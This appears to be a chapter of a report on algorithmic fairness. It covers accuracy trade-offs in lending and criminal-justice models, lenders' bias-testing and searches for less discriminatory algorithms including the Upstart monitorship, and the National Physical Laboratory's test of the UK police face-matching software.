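A developer who chooses one fairness test avoids the impossibility theorems but may still have to make less accurate decisions. If the scores are the best available and the cut-off is right, departing from it means approving someone less likely to repay or refusing someone more likely to. The size of the loss depends on who is close to the cut-off. Replacing 100 borrowers who each have a 60% chance of repaying with 100 who each have a 58% chance loses two repayments on average, while replacing them with 100 who each have a 40% chance loses 20.

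*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports very small losses in accuracy from making models fairer in four settings. One was a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, that could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The original models' true positive rate, the share of people who would return to jail that the models identified, was 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group so that the rates would match, then tested the models on later data. The disparity largely disappeared, and the share of selected people who really were at risk changed by less than one percentage point. The results were similar for housing inspections, school dropout and school fundraising.

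These programmes had places for only a small fraction of the people who needed them, so many strong candidates fell just below each cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the trade-off would be larger where resources are less scarce. A lender that approves two-thirds of its applicants may already have accepted the strong candidates. The lender also could not simply copy the method, because separate cut-offs by race would be disparate treatment.

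Alcarva (2026) provides more direct evidence in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, which tested models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Alcarva reports the results in AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy that Blattner and Nelson also used. None of the original models used sensitive characteristics as inputs.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
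|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical formula | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. Alcarva also tried reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight so that group membership and repayment are no longer linked in the data. Reweighing raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points, which means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model ranked the defaulter higher in 11 more.

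That is a small drop in AUC for a large change in approvals. The result does not contradict Blattner and Nelson's finding that giving minority cases more weight barely narrowed the accuracy gap, because Alcarva measured who got approved, not whether the scores were equally informative. AUC also does not fully measure the cost to a lender, because it averages over all pairs of applicants, while a lender's losses depend on how many extra defaulters it approves near the cut-off.

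Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that retraining a model with a different random starting point can reduce disparity without reducing accuracy.

Other researchers have found larger trade-offs. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, concluded from the Broward County data that the trade-off can be large when courts decide whom to detain before trial. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), stronger fairness requirements reduced accuracy in every dataset. In one simulated dataset, requiring both groups to have the same share of mistaken selections increased that share in both.

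These results are compatible because the studies used different fairness tests and starting models, and had different numbers of people close to the cut-off. A small loss of accuracy in one programme is therefore poor evidence about another. The loss also may not be real if the labels are wrong. A patrol model that no longer sends extra patrols to an over-policed district will look less accurate when its developers check it against the old arrest records, even if it now predicts crime better.

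### Who bears the cost?

In the lending example, suppose each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $1,500, so a loan breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment. The next table compares the original cut-off with three ways of equalising results. Group A's figure comes first in each pair.

| Rule | Reliable payers refused | Defaulters approved | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off of 60% | 80 / 120 | 60 / 80 | $990,000 |
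| Equal true positive rates, by approving more of group B | 80 / 60 | 60 / 170 | $915,000 |
| Equal approval rates, by approving more of group B | 80 / 44 | 60 / 224 | $850,000 |
| Equal true and false positive rates, by approving fewer of group A | 160 / 120 | 40 / 80 | $940,000 |

A single cut-off refuses loans to a larger share of reliable payers in group B than in group A. Equalising the true positive rates gets loans to 60 more reliable payers in group B, but 90 more people in that group default and may damage their credit records. The lender also loses $75,000, some of which it might recover by charging other customers more. Equalising both error rates by cutting approvals in group A costs the lender less, but it denies loans to 80 reliable payers in that group without providing any more loans to group B.

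These costs change if the scores underestimate how likely group B's members are to repay. Equalising the true positive rates in the table means approving 150 people with scores of 40%. If 70% of them would repay, the lender gains $37,500 from those loans instead of losing $75,000. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) uses a mathematical model to show that a lender that underestimates a group lends to too few of its members, so fairness requirements are more likely to benefit them.

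In criminal justice, the harm can fall on people who never appear in the data. To reduce COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the developer would have to give low scores to 384 more Black defendants who were not rearrested. No real score could pick out only those people. If half of the defendants whose scores fell went on to reoffend, another 384 reoffenders would have low scores too. If judges released them all, 384 people would avoid an unnecessary detention, but the victims of the other 384 would be harmed. The developer could also match the rates by giving high scores to 318 more white defendants who were not rearrested, but that would help nobody.

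*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff at France's financial supervisor, argues that a firm should make such choices explicitly and document them rather than leave them to its modelling team. The lender in the example would record why it preferred to refuse 60 more reliable payers, or to accept 90 more applicants who would default.

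## How do lenders test their models, and what does the testing change?

American lenders have probably been testing their systems for bias longer than any other industry, but they and their regulators keep most of this work confidential. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this work. Every interviewee at a lender subject to fair lending law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. The researchers found many of their interviewees through professional contacts and spoke to nobody at a smaller institution, so small lenders may do less. The interviews also took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026.

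### Rating the model, reviewing its inputs and measuring disparity

A lender first rates each model by risk, which depends mainly on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the fullest review, while one that forecasts call-centre staffing might get no bias test.

Reviewers then check the model's inputs for protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining input has a sensible connection with creditworthiness, and measure how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. Green inputs have a clear connection with credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and models may not use red ones. This review can still miss weak proxies that the model combines.

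For the riskiest models, lenders also compare results between groups, usually with the adverse impact ratio or the standardised mean difference. Regulators have not prescribed a method or a threshold, so practice varies. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. A lawyer said their bank often skipped the statistical test for models that used ordinary credit data, partly because staff were not sure what they would change if a model failed.

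Another lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. This check would catch a model that exaggerates a group's risk relative to the records, but it cannot catch an error in the records. In the earlier example of borrowers steered into expensive loans, a model that predicted a 12% default rate for the steered group would pass, although only 4% would have defaulted on ordinary loans.

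### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Mortgage applicants can tell the lender their race, but lenders seldom have this information for other loans, so they usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB used this method in a 2014 paper, and many lenders took that as a sign that regulators would accept it.

BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, which comes from census data. It then adjusts these shares according to where the applicant lives:

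P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Of every 100,000 Black people in the country, six live in her neighbourhood, compared with one of every 100,000 white people. Multiplying each surname share by the neighbourhood figure for that race gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that she is Black is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.6), or 80%. If she lived in a neighbourhood with one of every 100,000 Black people and four of every 100,000 white people, the estimate would fall to 14%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

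Mistakes in these estimates affect the measured disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its 1,000 Black applicants and 80% of its 1,000 white applicants, so the true adverse impact ratio is 0.75. If BISG puts a random 20% of each group in the other group, the approval rate will be 64% for the people it labels Black and 76% for those it labels white. The measured ratio is then 0.84, so a model that should fail the four-fifths rule passes.

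However, the mistakes are unlikely to be random, because BISG uses applicants' neighbourhoods to help estimate their race. The next table has the same overall approval rates, but applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods are richer and more likely to get a loan.

| Neighbourhood | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black | 800, of whom 55% approved | 200, of whom 60% approved |
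| Mostly white | 200, of whom 80% approved | 800, of whom 85% approved |

If BISG labels everyone according to the neighbourhood's majority, the approval rates appear to be 56% and 84%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. The lender now overstates the disparity, because it has counted the 200 Black applicants with the best chances of approval as white. An analyst can instead count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. If those probabilities are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 0.79, which is closer to the true ratio but still not equal to it.

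A lender therefore cannot assume that errors in BISG always hide discrimination or always exaggerate it. It could check the estimates against the answers of mortgage applicants who stated their race, though these applicants may differ from its other customers. Black and colleagues also argue that having an accepted way to estimate race discourages lenders from asking customers about it. Lenders have no comparable way to estimate most other protected characteristics, such as disability.

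### Why a fairer model may exist

If a lender finds a significant disparity, it may look for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Such a model can exist because two equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different applicants.

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from each of two groups, and 150 in each group would repay. Two models each approve 10 applicants per group who would default, and each model refuses 40 reliable payers across both groups. The first refuses 10 reliable payers in group A and 30 in group B, so the approval rates are 75% and 65%. The second refuses 20 reliable payers in each group, so both approval rates are 70%. Each model classifies 85% of applicants correctly. Switching to the second model costs the lender nothing, although ten more reliable payers in group A are refused loans.

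Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate, which computer scientists call "model multiplicity". This happens because training depends on arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training sample and which random numbers the program starts with. Different choices produce models that are similarly accurate but make mistakes about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a fairer alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact.

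A lender might object that equal approval rates must reduce accuracy when groups default at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They scored each model by the share of reliable payers it approves, minus the share of defaulters it approves weighted by how costly defaults are.

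Their result applies to the earlier example, in which 800 of 1,000 people in group A would repay, and 600 of 1,000 in group B. With a multiplier of one, a perfect model scores 1, but its approval rates differ by 20 points. The way to close the gap that lowers the score least is to refuse 200 reliable payers in group A, which brings it to 0.86. A model that scores more than 0.86 therefore cannot equalize its approval rates without lowering its score. The lender's actual model approved 86% of reliable payers and 23% of defaulters, so it scored only 0.62.

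The calculation counters the claim that a fairer model is mathematically impossible for this lender, but it does not help the lender find one. Like the experiment by Bell and colleagues in the previous section, it assumes that someone knows who would repay.

### Searching for the fairer model

Most of the people who spoke to Black and colleagues about searching for alternative models said that their firms mainly used "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model and measures its accuracy and disparity, then puts the input back and removes another. A model with 100 inputs yields 100 alternatives. This can work for a simple formula with few inputs, but it works less well for a complex model because the remaining inputs often carry the same information as the missing one.

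A few lenders instead generate thousands of models by varying the combination of inputs and the training settings. They then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1–2% of the original. One engineer's firm used demographic data only to assess models after training, and its lawyers accepted this because race played no direct part in building them. Samad and colleagues suggest that lenders also compare different families of model at the start, since they often choose one and then adjust only its settings.

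A mathematical search can be even more thorough. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A program looks for the weights that give the smallest disparity without increasing the share of reliable payers refused or the share of defaulters approved. If the search finishes, it has either found the linear model with the smallest disparity that meets these conditions on the data used, or proved that none exists.

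Gillis and colleagues ran 18 such audits on three public datasets and found a fairer alternative each time. One audit compared people with thin credit files to everyone else. The rate at which the original model wrongly refused reliable payers differed by 13.9 percentage points between the two groups. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points and made slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds. The improvements held up on new data in 15 of the 18 audits.

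Half of the 18 audits started from a more complex model and allowed error rates to rise by half a percentage point. Without that allowance, the researchers could not have found a linear alternative on one dataset. In four audits, the program ran out of time before proving that its answer was the best possible, even though the largest dataset of recognisable credit records covered only about 10,000 people.

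Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the fairest model is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But they also proved that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that is almost as fair. A lender therefore cannot use the difficulty of finding the fairest model as an excuse for missing a large improvement.

They also tested a very simple search. They trained 100 versions of a model on random samples of the same data, chose the version with the smallest disparity on a second set of records, and measured its performance on a third. On a dataset of people's incomes, this reduced the gap in selection rates by 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. One type also became more accurate, while another became significantly less accurate. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the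 search produced no significant improvement.

The third set of records is essential because the model that performs best out of 100 on one dataset does so partly by luck. Even in the successful search, where accuracy improved, the chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a firm searching in good faith will sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty with a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no fairer alternative exists.

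### When can the search stop?

A lender can always train one more model, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that compares the expected benefit of another model with its cost. The expected benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender cannot know either number, but it can calculate an upper limit for each.

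After t models, the chance of an improvement is at most:

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

α is the risk the lender accepts that this limit will be wrong at some point in the search. With α at 5%, the limit after 100 models is 7.4%. If the best model so far has a gap of five percentage points, the next can reduce it by at most five points, so the expected reduction is at most 0.074 × 5, or 0.37 points. If the lender decided in advance that an expected reduction below 0.4 points would not justify training another model, it can stop and show a regulator the calculation.

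Before the search begins, the 101st model has only about a 1% chance of beating the first 100. The formula's limit is higher because it must hold whenever the lender decides to stop, including after an unlucky run.

In tests on three public datasets, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by a few hundredths of a percentage point on average. The researchers estimated each model cost a small fraction of a cent to train.

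Lenders should expect smaller gains and higher costs. Hays and colleagues trained their models on samples of 3,000 records, but lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, and more data usually makes retrained models more alike. The rule also applies only to repeating the same training procedure, so a lender that stops after 100 models has not shown that different inputs, better data or another label would not help.

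### Separating builders from testers

Many lenders limit what bias testers can tell a model's builders about the faults they find. One team builds the model without access to data on race, and a second team estimates applicants' race and runs the tests. This separation is meant to prevent disparate treatment, since builders who could see applicants' race might use it in the model.

At some lenders, the builders cannot see the test results either. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the testers would instruct the builders to change a model without showing them the analysis. Suppose a model with 300 inputs refuses too many Black applicants who have little credit history. If the builders learn only that the model failed, they may spend weeks adjusting inputs unrelated to credit history, then send back a version that fails again.

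Keeping testers separate from builders was more manageable when models were small and easy to rebuild. To repair a complex model, testers need to understand it almost as well as its builders do, and one vendor said that a lender would in effect need two modelling teams. One engineer said they left a company partly because of this separation, after failing to persuade it to let data scientists consider fairness during development.

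Some lenders have started to relax the separation. In one arrangement, the builders finish the most accurate model they can, record that version, and only then test it for disparities. Another lender gives builders a tool that estimates a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone who tried 150 versions could work out which changes favour a particular group. That limit also restricts the search for a fairer model, which depends on comparing many versions.

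Similar concerns keep lenders from using newer methods that take account of race during training. The legality of these methods is disputed, and Black and colleagues disagree with lenders who assume they are illegal. Most interviewees thought lenders would need such methods to reduce bias in complex models.

### What independent monitors found at Upstart

Outsiders rarely get to examine a lender's model, but Upstart, an online lending platform, agreed to let them. Its model used information about applicants' education, and in 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged borrowers more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

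Public criticism led to one of the clearest changes to Upstart's model before the monitor began testing. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If a college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treated that college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

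The monitor first looked for proxies and found no strong evidence that any single input served as one for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs were good at predicting whether an applicant was 62 or older, but this did not appear to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. Upstart still tightened its limits on inputs related to age. The tests could not rule out that the model created proxies internally by combining inputs.

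When the monitor, Relman Colfax, then compared outcomes, it treated an approval gap as practically significant if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It treated a gap in interest rates as practically significant if the standardised mean difference was above 0.30. The approval gap it found for Black applicants in 2021 was still practically significant in early 2022. Upstart called such disparities an industry-wide problem that reflected decades of racial inequality, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

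The monitor searched for an alternative by varying the model's settings and combinations of inputs. To qualify, an alternative could not create a significant new disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one. The monitor found a model that would probably have met its standards and reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor did not recommend adopting the alternative. It recommended that Upstart repeat the search with each new version.

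Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including testing before every update and using the 0.90 threshold. The two sides could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should be willing to lose.

Suppose the original model is right about 80.0% of cases in a test sample, and its true accuracy could plausibly be between 79.0% and 81.0%. A fairer model scores 79.4% on the same sample. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within the original model's plausible range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Because both were tested on the same people, an unusual sample would affect their scores similarly, so Upstart might estimate the loss in accuracy at 0.6 points, give or take 0.2. It would conclude that the fairer model is less accurate.

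Upstart's method is better at detecting whether accuracy has fallen. The monitor wanted to know whether the fall was large enough to matter, but its range measures that imperfectly. A smaller test sample would widen the range, so the lender would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy simply because it had less data.

Estimating the effect on the business would be more direct, and the monitor tried this with mixed results. It expected alternative models to benefit Upstart directly but also to affect the lenders and investors who fund its loans, which could hurt Upstart. Upstart argued that it depends on these partners and that they are very sensitive to accuracy. But the monitor found that one potential alternative was almost as good as the original at predicting default. The original model also predicted early repayment, which reduces the interest that investors receive.

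The monitor warned that if lenders insist that a fairer model perform exactly as well as the original, they may rarely adopt one. In its experience, some loss of accuracy was common, because the developers had designed the original model to be as accurate as possible. Upstart instead proposed its own search based on adversarial debiasing, the technique that Alcarva tested. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the method. Citing operating costs, the company planned to use it mainly when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the method worked.

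The public statements at the end of the monitoring were more reassuring than the monitor's report. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model did not cause pricing disparities or include variables that implicated race or age. But the monitor had found gaps in interest rates, though too small to meet its threshold, and had said its tests could not conclusively rule out proxies.

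### Who decides whether to use the fairer model?

At the lenders in the interview study, the team that tests for bias usually advises the business executives, who make the decision. If a lender wants to release a model despite a disparity, staff often write a memo justifying the release to regulators. The memo describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results. It also lists any fairer alternatives and explains why the lender did or did not adopt them. One engineer said that company policy allowed an executive to decide that a fairer model was not worth the cost, as long as the business accepted the legal risk.

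Much of the argument inside lenders is about how much performance an alternative model can lose and still be acceptable, the same question that divided Upstart and its monitor. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three common standards. Some lenders allow a loss of one or two percentage points on their chosen measure, some allow a loss within the original model's margin of error, and others require only that the alternative outperform an older version of the model. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies would accept no loss. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

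Two interviewees thought lenders were applying a double standard. Models become less accurate as customers and economic conditions change, and a lender may let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining a model. If the lender accepts that loss for convenience, it can't easily justify rejecting a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity. A lender could reply that the losses add up, since a model that starts out less accurate will also deteriorate. Even so, it should be able to say how much the difference would cost.

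The interviews do not show how many people got loans because of bias testing, since Black and colleagues collected accounts of the process, not approval rates before and after a test. Interviewees may also have described their employers too favourably, though many of the accounts were critical. Some described searches for fairer models that were intended mainly to produce documents that would satisfy a regulator, while others described lenders that seriously tried to find such models.

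Interviewees were much clearer about why lenders test. Regulators can examine a lender's records and methods without waiting for a customer to complain, and staff said these examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said their institution searched for alternatives and documented the results mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. When the CFPB offered Upstart regulatory assurances in 2020, it required the company to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives. By contrast, a vendor familiar with insurance had not seen insurers regularly test for bias and did not expect them to start unless someone required it.

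## What happened when police face-matching software was tested for bias?

Face-matching software is easier to test for bias than a credit model. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but a laboratory can photograph volunteers and know which pictures show the same person. It can count the software's mistakes in each group without relying on arrests or any other unreliable label.

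Tests of police face-matching software have found large gaps in error rates between groups. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software on their national database was more likely to suggest the wrong person when searching for women, Black people or people aged 40 or under. They made a change that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed that change a month later.

### Why the errors are unequal

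The false positive rate in police searches is how often the software returns at least one candidate when the person searched for is not in the police's photograph collection.

Developers train the software to give similar strings of numbers to pictures of the same person and different strings to pictures of different people. If the training images include few women from a particular ethnic group, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell those women apart, and it may give them all similar strings. Two strangers from that group will then tend to get a higher similarity score than two strangers from a group that appears often in the training images.

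A small difference in average scores between groups can cause a large difference in false matches. Suppose comparisons of two different people score 0.30 on average in group A and 0.35 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. At a match threshold of 0.80, a false match requires a score at least five standard deviations above average in group A, but only four and a half in group B. If the scores follow a bell curve, false matches occur about once in 3.5 million comparisons in group A and once in 290,000 in group B.

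A police search makes many comparisons. If this software searched 180,000 photographs of people from the suspect's own group, it would return at least one innocent person in about 5% of searches for suspects in group A and 46% in group B. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would cut these rates to about 0.02% and 0.3%. Innocent people in both groups would be much safer, but group B's rate would be 19 times group A's, up from nine times.

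Poor photographs also cause errors. A dark or blurred image lowers the similarity score between two photographs of the same person, so a camera that underexposes dark skin can make the software miss more matches for dark-skinned people.

### What NIST found

Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka ran the best-known comparison in 2019 for NIST, the US standards institute. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, also acknowledges this finding in *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). The rates were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than men. Missed matches differed much less between groups.

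Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, unlike most of the others NIST tested. This suggests that the training images matter, since Chinese developers probably used more East Asian faces. The evidence is indirect, because NIST did not see the training images.

The industry replies that the best algorithms show very small differences between groups. The Security Industry Association, an American trade body, argued in 2022 that among the top 20 algorithms in NIST's tests, accuracy for Black and white men and women ranged only from 99.7% to 99.8%. The 2019 results partly support this. Some of the algorithms that search a whole collection, as police do, had no detectable gap in false positives, and these were also among the most accurate. A police force that chooses its software carefully may therefore avoid much of the problem.

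But a high ranking for accuracy does not guarantee a small gap between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports, citing the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, that the top-performing algorithm as of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. This compares one of the worst-served groups with one of the best-served, so most gaps will be smaller.

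The two claims can both be true of the same algorithm. Suppose it wrongly matches photographs of two different men once in every million comparisons, and photographs of two different women 358 times in every million. Rounded to one decimal place, it is 100.0% accurate for both sexes. The gap hardly matters when someone unlocks a phone, because the algorithm makes only one comparison. But in a search of a million photographs of people similar to the suspect, it would return about one innocent man for a male suspect, or about 358 innocent women for a female suspect.

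### The test of the Police National Database

British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014. The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*. An operator checks the software's possible matches before passing any to the investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

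The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, which is made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets under 18 and actors and extras from agencies. The pictures included custody-style portraits, selfies and phone photographs like those officers take in the street.

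The laboratory added the volunteers' portraits to about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the collection. It then ran 3,914 with the portrait removed, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

Without a threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the suspect is not in the collection. The next table gives the results at five thresholds. The second column shows the share of volunteers in the collection whom the software correctly found, and the columns after it show false positive rates.

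| Threshold | Correctly found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A test that compared only racial groups would have missed this difference. The rate was also higher for volunteers aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

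These errors put people in the police collection at risk, because officers may start to treat them as suspects. They do not directly harm the person in the submitted photograph. The software usually returns someone of the same sex and ethnic group as that person, so a high error rate in searches for Black women mostly affects other Black women.

Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. This ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap. At the 0.80 setting, the standard error for white volunteers is as large as their false positive rate, which implies that all their errors came from searches for a single person. One more white volunteer with a similar error would have roughly halved the ratio. The rate for Black women has a margin of error of about five percentage points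 either way, but even the low end of that range is far above the rate for white women.

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software returned no innocent people, but it missed more of the people it should have found, and the groups ranked differently. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. It found 83% of Black men, who had very few false positives at 0.80. A missed match may leave a victim's case unsolved, though it doesn't harm the culprit.

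On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The rate was still higher for Black women (1.2%) than for white women (zero), but the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at this threshold. The laboratory considers a system equitable if any difference between groups is absent, not statistically significant, or of no real consequence to the people affected. The second condition is a weak safeguard here because a test with only 60 Black women can miss a real difference. If 1.2% is the true rate, police would get an innocent candidate in 120 of every 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the collection.

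The error rates in police use probably differ from those in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, while a still from a shop camera may be blurred and badly framed. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, so it contains many more potential lookalikes. The laboratory tested only the software, not the officers who check its results.

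### Whose photographs the police submit

The test used similar numbers of searches for each group, but police search for some groups more often than others. The National Physical Laboratory therefore recalculated who would appear at the top of the list if the mix of groups searched for matched the population of England and Wales, or matched arrests.

With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the innocent people at the top of the list, and white men made up 4%. When each group's share of searches matched its share of arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. Without a threshold, the same change raised white men's share from 13% to 47%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of photographs can have a larger effect on who is returned than the algorithm's bias does.

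This doesn't mean the algorithm's bias is unimportant. The next table compares each group's share of the searches with its share of the innocent people returned first at a threshold of 0.70. The shares of searches are calculated from the arrest figures the laboratory used.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of innocent people returned first |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
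| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

In 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the collection, police would be looking for a Black woman about 10 times and a white man about 690 times. About 130 of the searches would return someone, and the first candidate would be a Black woman in about 12 of them and a white man in about 38. White men would be the largest group of innocent candidates, but Black women would appear far more often than their share of the searches would suggest.

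The same calculation shows why better software cannot remove every disparity. Suppose an algorithm returns an innocent person in 1% of searches, whatever the suspect's race. If a force submits 9,000 photographs of Black suspects and 1,000 of white suspects, about 90 searches for Black suspects and 10 for white suspects will return an innocent person. A force that concentrates its investigations in certain neighbourhoods, perhaps because of the patrol patterns described earlier, will expose more people who look like those residents to false matches.

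There is some evidence that British police select people unevenly. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone in the street and search for that person's face. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people selected for these checks in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. The comparison is rough, since the people officers meet in the street may not resemble the population as a whole. A bias test of the software would not measure this selection.

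### Why police chiefs reversed the higher threshold

The Home Office had some evidence of unequal errors before 2024. Cognitec's algorithm was updated in 2021. In Home Office tests the following year, it returned seven times as many correct matches as before. The same tests found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold in 2024 after a further review by the National Physical Laboratory. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the change significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold the following month. The council and the Home Office have refused to say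 what threshold the system uses.

The forces had a serious argument against the higher threshold. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches on the laboratory's photographs by only about seven percentage points, but it cut possible matches in real searches by three-quarters. Crime-scene pictures are often poor, so even the right person may get a modest score. If many of the lost candidates were the culprits, the higher threshold left burglars and rapists unidentified while protecting some innocent people. DESIblitz reported that the council's lead for the database said the decision was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public.

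Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether face matching is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He thinks convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and says false matches also waste police time.

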